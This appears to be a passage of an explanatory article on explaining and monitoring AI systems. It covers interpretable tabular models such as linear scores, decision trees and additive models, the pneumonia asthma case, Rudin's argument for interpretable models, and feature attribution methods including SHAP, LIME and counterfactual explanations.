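# Explaining and monitoring AI systems by model type: interpretable models, feature attribution, attention maps and LLM logging

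## Four kinds of system and what can be explained in each

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field that develops ways to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. AI monitoring means measuring a system after its release to find out whether it still works. Companies do both, partly because regulators expect it and partly because engineers need to locate a failure before they can repair it. The methods vary a great deal with the kind of system. For example, a technique that clearly explains a loan refusal may not help at all in working out why a group of AI agents booked the wrong flight.

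### The four classes and their units

The simplest case is a model that uses tabular data, which is laid out like a spreadsheet, with one row per case and one named column per fact. A bank's credit model, for example, estimates an applicant's chance of default from her income, existing debt and payment history. Each column had a meaning before anyone built the model, so the estimate can be explained by named features, such as debt that raised the applicant's estimated risk and steady income that lowered it.

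A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of simple numerical units, and training sets the strengths of the connections between them (the weights). One such network might take the pixels of a photograph and return the name of a bird species. Another might take a job advertisement, which software has split into words and word fragments called tokens, and return "IT" or "not IT". A pixel has no fixed meaning, because the same position in the grid can hold part of a beak in one photograph and empty sky in the next. An explanation can therefore only mark regions of one picture, and a person has to identify a marked region as a beak.

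A large language model (LLM) is also a deep network that works on tokens, but it writes text, whereas the job-advertisement classifier picks a label. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of the likelier tokens at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same question can therefore get different answers, as Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), which works with financial supervisors. Suppose an insurer's LLM assistant tells a customer that her policy covers flood damage. The model received her question, the policy document, the earlier conversation and the company's instructions, which together make up its context. She and the insurer want to know which clause, if any, the answer is based on, so the unit of explanation is a passage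 of context.

The last class is several agents under orchestration. An agent is a language model that acts in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a booking system and reading the results. Orchestration is the software that divides a task among several agents and passes work between them. An airline might have one agent look up a passenger's booking, another check the fare rules and another issue the new ticket. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, describe what a single agent does as a trajectory:

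τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

At step t, the agent is in state s_t, takes action a_t and receives observation o_t. The sequence succeeds or fails as a whole, and the unit of explanation is a single step. A system with several agents has several such sequences, plus hand-overs in which one agent's output becomes part of another's input.

These classes are separated by what someone wants explained. They overlap technically, since the airline's agents are LLMs and an LLM is a deep network. Chaduvula and colleagues call a system "static" whenever only a single prediction is being explained, even if the system repeats many calculations to produce it. For the purpose of explanation, an LLM that labels one job advertisement as IT or not IT therefore belongs with the text classifiers.

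### Why a method may not carry over

Feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to one output. For a credit model with twenty columns, it produces twenty numbers, each labelled with its column's name, and a loan officer can read them.

The same idea can be applied to the insurer's assistant. If the context is 3,000 tokens long and the answer is 300, a full attribution is a table of around 900,000 numbers, because each token of the answer is a separate prediction. The total is somewhat higher because each new token also depends on the part of the answer already written. The customer asked about a clause, so somebody has to add up the numbers over each clause and over the sentence about flood damage. Different ways of adding can rank different clauses first, so even correct arithmetic may not answer her question.

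Agents present a different problem. Suppose the ticketing agent books the wrong day. An attribution on its final call to the booking system might show, correctly, that the date in its instructions determined the call. But the error happened four steps earlier, when another agent misread a time zone. Chaduvula and colleagues tested attribution against records of whole runs and found that it could not reliably locate such failures. They also observe that explaining an agent means answering a different question: why it took this action now, given the other actions open to it. A list of input scores has no entry for a tool that the agent could have called but didn't.

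Conversely, a step-by-step record doesn't suit the credit model, because it would contain only one step and an applicant would learn nothing from reading it.

### Explanation and monitoring

An explanation accounts for why a system produced a particular output. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the term more broadly, as any "evidence, support, or reasoning" about a system's output or process. This includes documentation of the design and training data.

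Monitoring, in its core sense, means checking whether a system still behaves as intended, but this term too is used more loosely. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation. The paper divides monitoring into six categories, including security, compliance with rules and steady service from the infrastructure. The core sense corresponds to the category it calls functionality monitoring.

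Explanation and monitoring cannot replace each other. If a recession changes who defaults, a bank could still explain every loan refusal correctly while its model gets steadily worse at predicting defaults. The bank would discover the problem only by comparing predicted with actual defaults, and that comparison would not explain why any particular applicant was refused. Phillips and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a bird classifier receives a photograph of an apple. If the classifier returns "robin", a heatmap can mark the red patch that led to the answer. It is more important to know that people have started sending in pictures of fruit, and a single heatmap is a poor way to discover that.

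Randomness makes monitoring more important for LLMs and agents. Tests before release take place mostly in controlled settings, and Rao and colleagues stress that a system may behave differently under the same input conditions. One bad answer might be due to chance or might be the first sign that something has changed. An operator needs records of many runs to tell which.

### Two words with opposite meanings

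Writers on this subject disagree about what "explainability" and "interpretability" mean. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define interpretability as the extent to which a person can understand a model's inner workings, or how it arrived at an output, and explainability as the extent to which someone can explain to a person why the model produced that output. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the agency's risk management framework, reverses the terms. It defines explainability as how the system reached a decision, and interpretability as why it did and what the decision means to the user. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge the conflict in a footnote. NIST is revising the framework, so its definitions may change.

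The choice of definition matters because supervisors use these words in rules. If a contract required a bank's credit model to be "interpretable", a deep network would probably fail under the FSI paper's definition, since nobody can follow its calculation. Under NIST's definition, the vendor could meet much of the requirement by describing why the model made each recommendation, and a separate program could write that description afterwards.

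*Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, notes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field. It adopts "explainability" as the umbrella term, which it defines as a property of a system that lets a given audience understand the reasons for the system's behaviour.

An *interpretable model* is a model whose own calculation a person can read and follow, such as a short decision tree or an additive score. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. "Explainability" can keep its loose ISO/IEC sense, as a name for the whole subject. Whether a model is interpretable is a matter of degree and depends largely on its size. A person could not realistically follow a decision tree with two thousand branches. Pérez-Cruz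 and colleagues cite work suggesting that people can take in only about seven rules or nodes at once.

### One case or the whole model

A local explanation covers one output, and a global explanation covers the model's general behaviour. "Your mortgage would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower" is a local explanation, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give as an example of wording suited to a layperson. A ranking of the factors that weigh most in credit scores across all applicants is global. Customers mostly want local explanations, while developers, validators and regulators have more use for global ones. A short decision tree provides both, because the whole tree is the global explanation and one applicant's path through it is the local one.

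For other models, moving between local and global explanations can lead to serious errors. Suppose a long repayment term raises the estimated risk by 4 percentage points for older applicants and lowers it by 4 points for younger ones, and the two groups are equal in size. The average effect is zero, so a global summary built on averages would rank the repayment term as irrelevant, although it changed the estimate for every person in the data. Plots that draw a separate curve for each case reveal this cancellation. Generalising from a local explanation is also risky, because the factor that decided one application near the threshold may hardly matter for anyone else.

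### What the investigator can get at

The choice of method also depends on how much of the model an investigator can reach.

| Level of access | What it permits | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Changing the input and seeing whether the answer changes | Direct measurement of small effects; any method that reads the model's internals |
| Outputs with probabilities | Measuring how far each change moves the probability | Exact gradients, internal activations and attention maps |
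| Weights and gradients | Inspecting any part of the model's calculation | No method that works on the model alone; the training data and the records of outside tools may still be missing |

If a system returns probabilities, an investigator can see the effect of a change too small to alter the decision. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 10%, and one applicant's is 18%. An investigator lowers the applicant's debt by a tenth, and the estimate falls to 15%. If the investigator sees only decisions, both results are "refused" and debt appears not to matter. The investigator can then keep lowering the debt until the decision changes, which yields a counterfactual explanation like the mortgage sentence above. With probabilities, the investigator sees the drop of 3 percentage points on the first attempt. If an LLM returns only text, an investigator can roughly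 estimate the missing probabilities by running the same prompt a hundred times and counting the answers, but this takes a hundred times the computation.

Access to the weights brings gradients. A gradient holds, for each input, the rate at which the output changes as that input changes. An investigator who has only probabilities can approximate the gradient by nudging one input at a time:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)] / h

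Here f is the model's output, x is the input, h is a small step and eᵢ picks out the i-th input value. This method takes one run for the original input and one more for each input value. Twenty numerical columns need 21 runs, a negligible amount of computation. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values and would need 150,529 runs, whereas someone with the weights can obtain all the gradients in a single backward pass. The method doesn't work on text because there is no small step from one word to another, so investigators delete or replace words instead.

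Contracts often determine a firm's level of access to a model before anyone considers how to explain it. Most financial firms cannot afford to build their own LLMs, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they use, because it came from third parties. A bank cannot inspect even a five-rule decision tree if it rents the model through a vendor's interface. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that future behaviour is hard to assess even for models with public weights.

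### Faithful, stable, useful

An explanation can be good or bad in at least three ways, and success in one guarantees nothing about the others.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computed. An explanation of a wrong decision can still be faithful, and that is what an engineer hopes to find. Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly. Researchers often measure it by ranking the input features by importance before and after the change and correlating the two rankings. Usefulness is the degree to which a particular reader can understand the explanation and act on it. Phillips and colleagues similarly distinguish between an explanation that is "meaningful" to its audience and one that is accurate, and they note that greater accuracy can make an explanation less accessible.

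Suppose a lender's software attaches the sentence "your income was too low" to every refusal. The explanation is stable, and applicants understand it and may act on it by looking for better-paid work. But if the model refused them because of their postcodes, the explanation is false, and interviewing applicants who were satisfied with it would not reveal this.

A complete printout of a model's weights fails in the opposite way. GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, has 175 billion weights. Together with the input and the rules for combining the two, they give an exact account of the calculation, but it is too long for any person to use.

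Instability is harder to judge. If a model applies one set of rules to incomes below £30,000 and another set above, two applicants who earn £29,990 and £30,010 may get very different explanations, and both can be faithful because the model itself treats the applicants differently. An attribution method that relies on random sampling might produce a similar difference even when the model's calculation has barely changed. Someone who sees only the two explanations cannot tell which has happened. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list the lack of any universally accepted measure of an explanation's correctness among the main limitations of current techniques. An interpretable model avoids this problem because anyone can check the explanation against the calculation itself.

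## Models on tabular data that can be read directly

A bank that wants to check a credit model's explanations against its calculation can choose from three main kinds of model. A linear score adds up weighted facts about an applicant. A decision tree sorts applicants with a series of questions, and a generalized additive model adds up values read from curves. If the model is small, a person can redo any of these calculations by hand.

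### Linear scores

A linear score multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant. Suppose the bank's model adds 0.35 for each missed payment. An applicant who has missed two gets 0.7, and the model converts her income and her debt ratio in the same way:

score = −2.0 + 0.4 (income) + 0.9 (debt ratio) + 0.7 (missed payments) = 0

The −2.0 is the baseline, the score of someone whose three terms are all zero. Her income term is positive because her income is low, which raises the risk. The score is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. Logistic regression, the usual method for fitting such a model, turns it into a probability:

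p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives 50%, and the baseline alone gives 12%. Debt contributed most to the rise from the baseline, followed by missed payments and then income. This explanation is faithful because its terms are the numbers that the model added.

However, log-odds are awkward to translate into probabilities. Adding 0.7 always roughly doubles the odds, but the change in percentage points depends on everything else about the applicant. Two missed payments raise the probability from 12% to 21% for someone at the baseline and from 33% to 50% for this applicant, so it would be wrong to tell every applicant that two missed payments add 17 points.

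### Decision trees

A decision tree applies one test at a time. For example, a tree for loan applications might first test whether the applicant has missed more than one payment this year and, if she has, whether her debt is above 40% of her income. If both are true, she reaches a leaf, or end point, where 50 of 100 past applicants defaulted, and the tree returns 50%. The path to that leaf explains her result. Trees handle combinations easily, since the debt test can apply only to people who have missed payments. A linear score can't do that unless someone adds a term for the combination.

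The usual fitting method is greedy. The software tries every question, keeps the one that best separates defaulters from the rest, and repeats the search inside each branch. It never revisits an early choice, so the tree may be larger than necessary. A newer method, Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees, searches for a provably optimal tree. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that it produced much smaller trees with slightly lower accuracy and took about a hundred times as long to train.

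### Additive models

A generalized additive model (GAM) keeps the addition of a linear score but replaces each weight with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, such as the probability of default. The link function g converts it to the scale on which the terms add up (log-odds in the credit example). β₀ is the baseline, and each f, called a shape function, is a curve for one column. The debt curve might stay flat up to a ratio of 30% and then climb steeply. If every curve is a straight line, the formula is a linear score again.

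Fitting software normally shifts each curve so that its average over the training data is zero. A value above zero then means higher risk than average, and deleting a whole curve doesn't raise or lower the predictions overall.

Curves for single columns can't represent a combination. The long repayment term that raised the risk for older applicants and lowered it for younger ones, for instance, would get a flat curve. The extended model, often written GA²M, adds terms for pairs of columns:

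g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each pair term is a surface that software can draw as a heat map, for example with age on one axis and repayment term on the other.

The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a widely used program for fitting such models, and it works on one feature at a time. At first all the curves are flat and every applicant gets the baseline. The program calculates how far each prediction is from the actual outcome. It then grows a very small decision tree that uses only income to predict those errors, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the income curve. It recalculates the errors, does the same for the debt ratio, and continues through the other features, usually for thousands of rounds. Each income tree uses only income, so together they add up to a single income curve.

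The program then adds pairs of columns. It ranks the possible pairs by how much each would reduce the remaining errors and keeps the best few. A table with 46 columns has 1,035 possible pairs, and a well-known medical model of this kind used ten.

### The asthma pattern

That model grew out of a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks gave the best predictions. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

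The project also tested a system that learned readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide whom to send home, it would have denied patients with asthma the intensive care that lowered their risk.

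The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received faster care and so looked safer than they were. The researchers chose logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the negative weight for asthma and change it.

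In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem and fitted an additive model to data on 14,199 patients. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, as did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed. A doctor can delete or redraw such a term. The model had the highest AUC of the five they compared, at 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression.

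Repairing the model takes human judgement, because too few asthmatics in the data went without intensive care to show how high the redrawn risk should be. Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unedited version good for health insurers, who want to predict outcomes under normal care. A hospital has to correct it before using it to choose treatments.

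### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that models for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment should be interpretable from the start. She mainly criticizes training a black box, a model too complicated or secret for anyone to follow, and then building a second model to explain it. A second model that matched the black box completely would make the black box unnecessary, but if it matches only 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong and the user doesn't know which ones.

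A model can closely match another model's outputs and still calculate them differently. COMPAS is a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the program's scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are both correlated with race, so an imitation could rely on race even if COMPAS relies on age and criminal history instead.

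Complexity also makes human error more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. Rudin notes that COMPAS does not use the seriousness of the current charge, and that many judges may not know this. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts new arrests as well as COMPAS does.

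Her point about imperfect copies is strongest against a second model built to imitate the first on every case. Attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME explain only one decision at a time, so they have much less to reproduce.

Critics usually reply to Rudin that interpretable models are less accurate, and that inaccuracy harms people too. The pneumonia researchers accepted lower accuracy, losing 0.09 of AUC on one dataset and about 0.02 on another. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. She writes that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful columns. In her work on failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Reading the models helped her team find faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

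### How much accuracy is lost

Billa and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison of interpretable models, testing nine methods for predicting quantities and seven for yes-or-no outcomes on 216 real datasets. For quantities, there was a clear ranking, with the EBM first, symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula) close behind, and linear models near the bottom. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, the EBM had a slight lead and most of the other methods had overlapping results. A bank may therefore find that its logistic regression does as well as a more elaborate method. The study included no black-box models, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model instead.

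Koike (2026), in *BAM*, did include them. He compared several additive models with a neural network and with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many trees, as an EBM does, but each tree can use any combination of columns, so the trees cannot be merged into one curve per column. Two of his six datasets gave opposite results. The task in Bikeshare is to predict demand for hired bicycles, and the task in Diabetes is to predict who has the disease.

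| Model | Bikeshare: typical error (lower is better) | Diabetes: AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 141.9 | 0.825 |
| EBM, single columns only | 99.8 | 0.829 |
| EBM with pairs | 49.4 | 0.831 |
| Better of XGBoost and the neural network | 40.6 | 0.824 |

On Bikeshare, adding pair terms halved the EBM's error, which Koike attributes to strong interactions between columns. For example, the morning rush happens on working days, so the hour is of little use without the day. A black box still did better. On Diabetes, the linear model was within 0.007 of the best result, which came from another additive model with pair terms, and the black boxes offered no improvement. Koike did not tune any of the comparison models, and tuning might change the small differences.

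Interpretable models now compete with tabular foundation models as well as boosted trees. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained in advance on many tables, often synthetic ones. Given a table of past cases and a new row, it predicts the new row's outcome without further training. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, ranked six models on small regression datasets. TabPFN, a foundation model, had an average rank of 1.63, followed by the EBM with 2.26, XGBoost with 3.30 and linear regression with 4.33. Ranks don't show how large the gaps were, and this EBM benefited from TabPFN, which the researchers used to choose its feature pairs. Caruana, who helped develop the EBM, is a co-author.

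The EBM did less well in a larger comparison. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) launched a public leaderboard with 16 models and 51 datasets. The EBM ranked below all three boosted-tree programs but above random forests, an older method that averages many trees. Foundation models did best on small datasets. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduces an extension of the leaderboard that covers 142 datasets, including harder tasks such as predicting for a hospital absent from the training data. Foundation models matched or beat the alternatives on tables of up to 100,000 rows, while boosted trees and conventional neural networks did best on larger tables and on tasks like the unseen-hospital one. The extension tested a linear model but no EBM, and some of its authors work at Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN.

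Rudin's claim therefore holds for some datasets but not others, and the column names aren't enough to tell which. A bank can find out by training a black box on its own data and comparing its performance with that of an interpretable model. Rudin accepts this use of black boxes, as benchmarks for the model that will make the decisions.

Some researchers are trying to make the foundation models themselves easier to inspect. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, changed the last step of one so that every prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes:

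ŷ(x) = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_n y_n

A loan officer could list the past applicants with the largest weights and look at what happened to them. However, the weights depend on a similarity score that the network calculates for each pair of applicants, and a person can't follow that calculation, so the officer wouldn't know why those applicants counted as similar. On 55 datasets, the altered model performed about as well as ordinary foundation models.

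### Where a readable model can mislead

A model divides weight between correlated columns more or less arbitrarily. If the bank's table contains both annual income and monthly take-home pay, which rise and fall together, the 0.4 for income in the worked example could belong entirely to annual income. It could also be split into 0.2 for each column, or 0.9 for one and −0.5 for the other. All three versions give almost the same probability for every applicant, so the data provide little reason to prefer one. But an applicant who asked how her take-home pay affected the result would get a different answer from each version. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a column can change the curves of the remaining columns. The curves describe what the model calculates, but are poor evidence about what would happen if an applicant's pay went up.

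The same trouble affects whole models. The *Rashomon set*, which takes its name from a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime, is the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one:

R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Here L is a model's error, f* is the best model available, and ε is a small tolerance. COMPAS, which uses more than 130 facts, and the three-rule model, which uses two, are about equally accurate. Likewise, one good credit model might reject an applicant because of her debts and another because of her missed payments. Each explanation would be faithful to its own model, but the data would support the other reason too. Having many good models also helps Rudin's case, because a larger set is more likely to include one that people can read.

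Curves that are easy to draw can still be hard to interpret. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86, then falls after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement or a change of insurance might explain the first jump. The fall probably comes from having too few very old patients. Readers can't tell from the curve alone whether a change in risk is a real effect or an accident of the sample. Smoother curves missed details and were less accurate on the pneumonia data. Koike's own method, BAM, allows only simple hill- or valley-shaped surfaces, 15 of them in his main test. This simplicity raised its error on Bikeshare to 66.0, about a third higher than that of the EBM with pairs.

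Size can also make these models hard to read. Bikeshare has 13 columns, and the EBM's default setting allows five pairs per column, so the version that halved the error may have had 65 heat maps on top of its 13 curves. Caruana and colleagues built another additive model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They showed only the six largest terms for each of three patients. Trees grow even faster. Billa and colleagues limited theirs to six questions in a row, which already allows 64 leaves, because deeper trees would often have had hundreds or thousands of nodes.

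### Do visible weights help people catch errors?

The asthma story suggests that people who can see inside a model will notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and participants either saw its weights or saw it as a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

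People who saw the weights of the two-input model were better at guessing what it would predict. They didn't follow its good predictions any more closely, even though most people would have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting the model's price than by adjusting it.

To test whether participants could spot the model's errors, the researchers showed them an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced the apartment far too high. In the first two experiments, participants who could see the weights corrected this price less than those who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the unusual layout.

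Their later results fit that suspicion. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing its weights no longer did any harm. In the fourth, seeing the weights did harm again, but the effect essentially disappeared for participants who read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. A lender could do the same by asking loan officers for their opinion before they see the model's output and by flagging unusual applications.

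The participants were members of the public. Professional underwriters might do better, but expertise may not be enough. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024), even skilled participants who were given the coefficients of a small logistic model could not reliably work out how its output would change with the inputs.

Visible weights did help the researchers in the apartment study, who designed the three-bathroom apartment by searching the coefficients for a case that the model would get badly wrong. Someone who audits a model before release has time for that kind of search, but a loan officer with a queue of applications usually doesn't.

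## Feature attribution for tabular models that cannot be read directly

A bank that uses boosted trees or a neural network has no short list of weights to show an applicant, so it needs a post-hoc explanation. For tabular data, the most common kind is feature attribution. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it.

### Dividing a prediction between features

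Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953. When several players earn a payoff together, each player's share is the amount she adds when she joins, averaged over every order in which the players could join. Applied to a prediction, the rule treats the features as the players and the predicted risk as the payoff.

Suppose an applicant has high debt and missed payments. Her predicted risk of default is 10% with neither feature known, 20% with only the debt known, 30% with only the missed payments known, and 60% with both.

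| Order of arrival | Debt adds | Missed payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, then missed payments | 10 points | 40 points |
| Missed payments, then debt | 30 points | 20 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 points | 30 points |

The shares add up to 50 percentage points, the gap between the 10% baseline and the 60% prediction. Separately, the two features add 10 and 20 points, so the other 20 come from their combination. Shapley's rule splits those 20 points equally between the features. The equal split is a convention, since nothing in the model assigns half of the combined effect to debt.

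With n features, the value for feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i, including the empty group. The term v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. If the model has only two features, this fraction is always one half.

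The 20% is the average prediction for people with high debt, some of whom have also missed payments. It is not the prediction for someone with high debt and a clean record, so the applicant can't conclude that a clean record would lower her risk by 30 points.

### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley's formula to a single output of a model. Lundberg and Lee based their case for SHAP on three properties that an attribution should have. The baseline and the attributions should add up to the prediction. A missing feature should have an attribution of zero. If a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same regardless of the other features, that feature's attribution should not fall. Among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values have all three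 properties.

Shapley values can be uninformative even though they are the only solution to their axioms. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a model that multiplies its inputs. If the inputs are independent and each averages zero, they all get equal shares. For example, inputs of 10 and 0.1 give an output of 1, and each gets 0.5. The equal split is defensible because the product needs both factors, but it hides how much more unusual one value is than the other.

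SHAP measures everything from an average. For a linear model with independent features, each attribution is the feature's weight times the distance between the applicant's value and the mean:

φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − mean of xᵢ)

The linear credit score described earlier added 0.35 for each missed payment. If the average applicant has missed one, SHAP attributes 0.35 to missed payments for an applicant who has missed two. It attributes zero for an applicant who has missed one, although the weight is the same. The bank could instead use the average *approved* applicant as the baseline, which would change these values.

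The full calculation requires rapidly more computation as columns are added. Twenty columns form 1,048,576 groups, and if the software estimates v(S) from 100 background cases for each group, one explanation takes more than 100 million runs of the model.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in the same paper, uses only a sample of the groups. It describes each group as a row of ones and zeros for known and unknown features, then fits a linear regression that predicts v(S) from those rows. The coefficients estimate the Shapley values if each group gets this weight:

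π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

C(n, |S|) is the number of groups of that size. With 20 columns, a group of one feature has a weight of 0.05 and a group of ten has a weight of about one millionth. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty group and the full group, so the software forces the regression to match the baseline and the prediction exactly. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) used 3,000 samples for a credit dataset with 20 columns, after checking that more would make little difference. KernelSHAP needs only the model's numerical outputs, so it works through a vendor's interface that returns probabilities.

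TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee described in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), is faster but needs access to the trees themselves. When a tree asks about debt, every group that includes debt follows the applicant's branch. Groups without debt go down both branches, in proportion to the training cases that took each one. The algorithm tracks only the proportion of groups that reaches each leaf, so it doesn't have to handle them one at a time. Its running time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves in any tree and D is the maximum depth. For 500 trees with 64 leaves and six levels, this product is about 1.2 million.

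### LIME

LIME is a year older than SHAP and takes a different approach. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed explaining a prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around one case. For a loan applicant, the software creates variants of her application with slightly different debt, income and so on, and runs the bank's model on each. It then fits a short linear formula to the results and gives more weight to the variants that are most like her:

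explanation = argmin over g of Σ π(z) [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the bank's model, g is a candidate formula, z is a variant and π(z) is its closeness to the applicant. Ω(g) penalizes complexity to keep the formula short. "Argmin" means the software picks the g with the smallest total.

The user has to choose how far the variants may differ from the applicant. Suppose risk stays flat up to a debt ratio of 30% and then climbs steeply, and the applicant's ratio is 28%. LIME's formula gives debt no effect if the variants range from 27% to 29%, but a strong effect if they range from 15% to 45%. Each formula fits its own variants well.

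Lundberg and Lee point out that KernelSHAP solves the same kind of equation as LIME with different weights. LIME's usual weights are a rule of thumb, and its terms need not add up to the prediction. A LIME coefficient for debt is normally the rate at which predicted risk changes as debt changes, while a SHAP value is debt's share of the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and the average prediction. An applicant with average debt could therefore have a large LIME coefficient for debt and a SHAP value of zero.

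### Counterfactual explanations

An applicant who wants a loan may care less about shares and slopes than about what would change the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in the context of the EU's data protection law. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) defines a counterfactual as the closest point that gets a different label:

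x* = argmin over x′ of d(x, x′), subject to decision(x′) ≠ decision(x)

Here x is the actual application, x′ is an altered one and d is a measure of distance.

Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 10%, and this applicant would pass if she owed £3,000 less or had one fewer missed payment. To compare the two changes, the software has to convert pounds and payments to a common scale. If debts typically vary by £6,000 between applicants and missed payments by one, then £3,000 is half a typical difference and one missed payment is a whole one, so the software recommends paying off debt. A distance that only counted the number of altered columns would rank the two changes equally.

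The closest alternative may also be useless if it requires a change nobody can make, such as becoming five years younger. Kumar and colleagues therefore point to methods that search only among characteristics a person can change. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proves that no single method can satisfy all the requirements that people might reasonably impose. One such requirement is that everyone who receives the same decision should get the same explanation, which may suit a description of the bank's general policy but not advice to one applicant.

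A counterfactual doesn't need a baseline, and a bank can check it by running the model again on the altered application. But it is only a claim about the model. Paying off £3,000 might use up the applicant's savings, and if the model also uses savings, it might still reject her application.

### The usual global summaries

To see how a model treats applicants in general, developers often use permutation importance or partial dependence. Permutation importance measures how much the model's accuracy falls when the software shuffles one column, such as debt, among applicants. For partial dependence, the software sets everyone's debt ratio to 10%, averages the predictions, repeats this at 20%, 30% and so on, and plots the averages as a curve. These averages can hide opposite effects, as in the earlier example of the long repayment term. Developers also rank columns by the average size of their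 SHAP values across many people.

### What happens to the missing features

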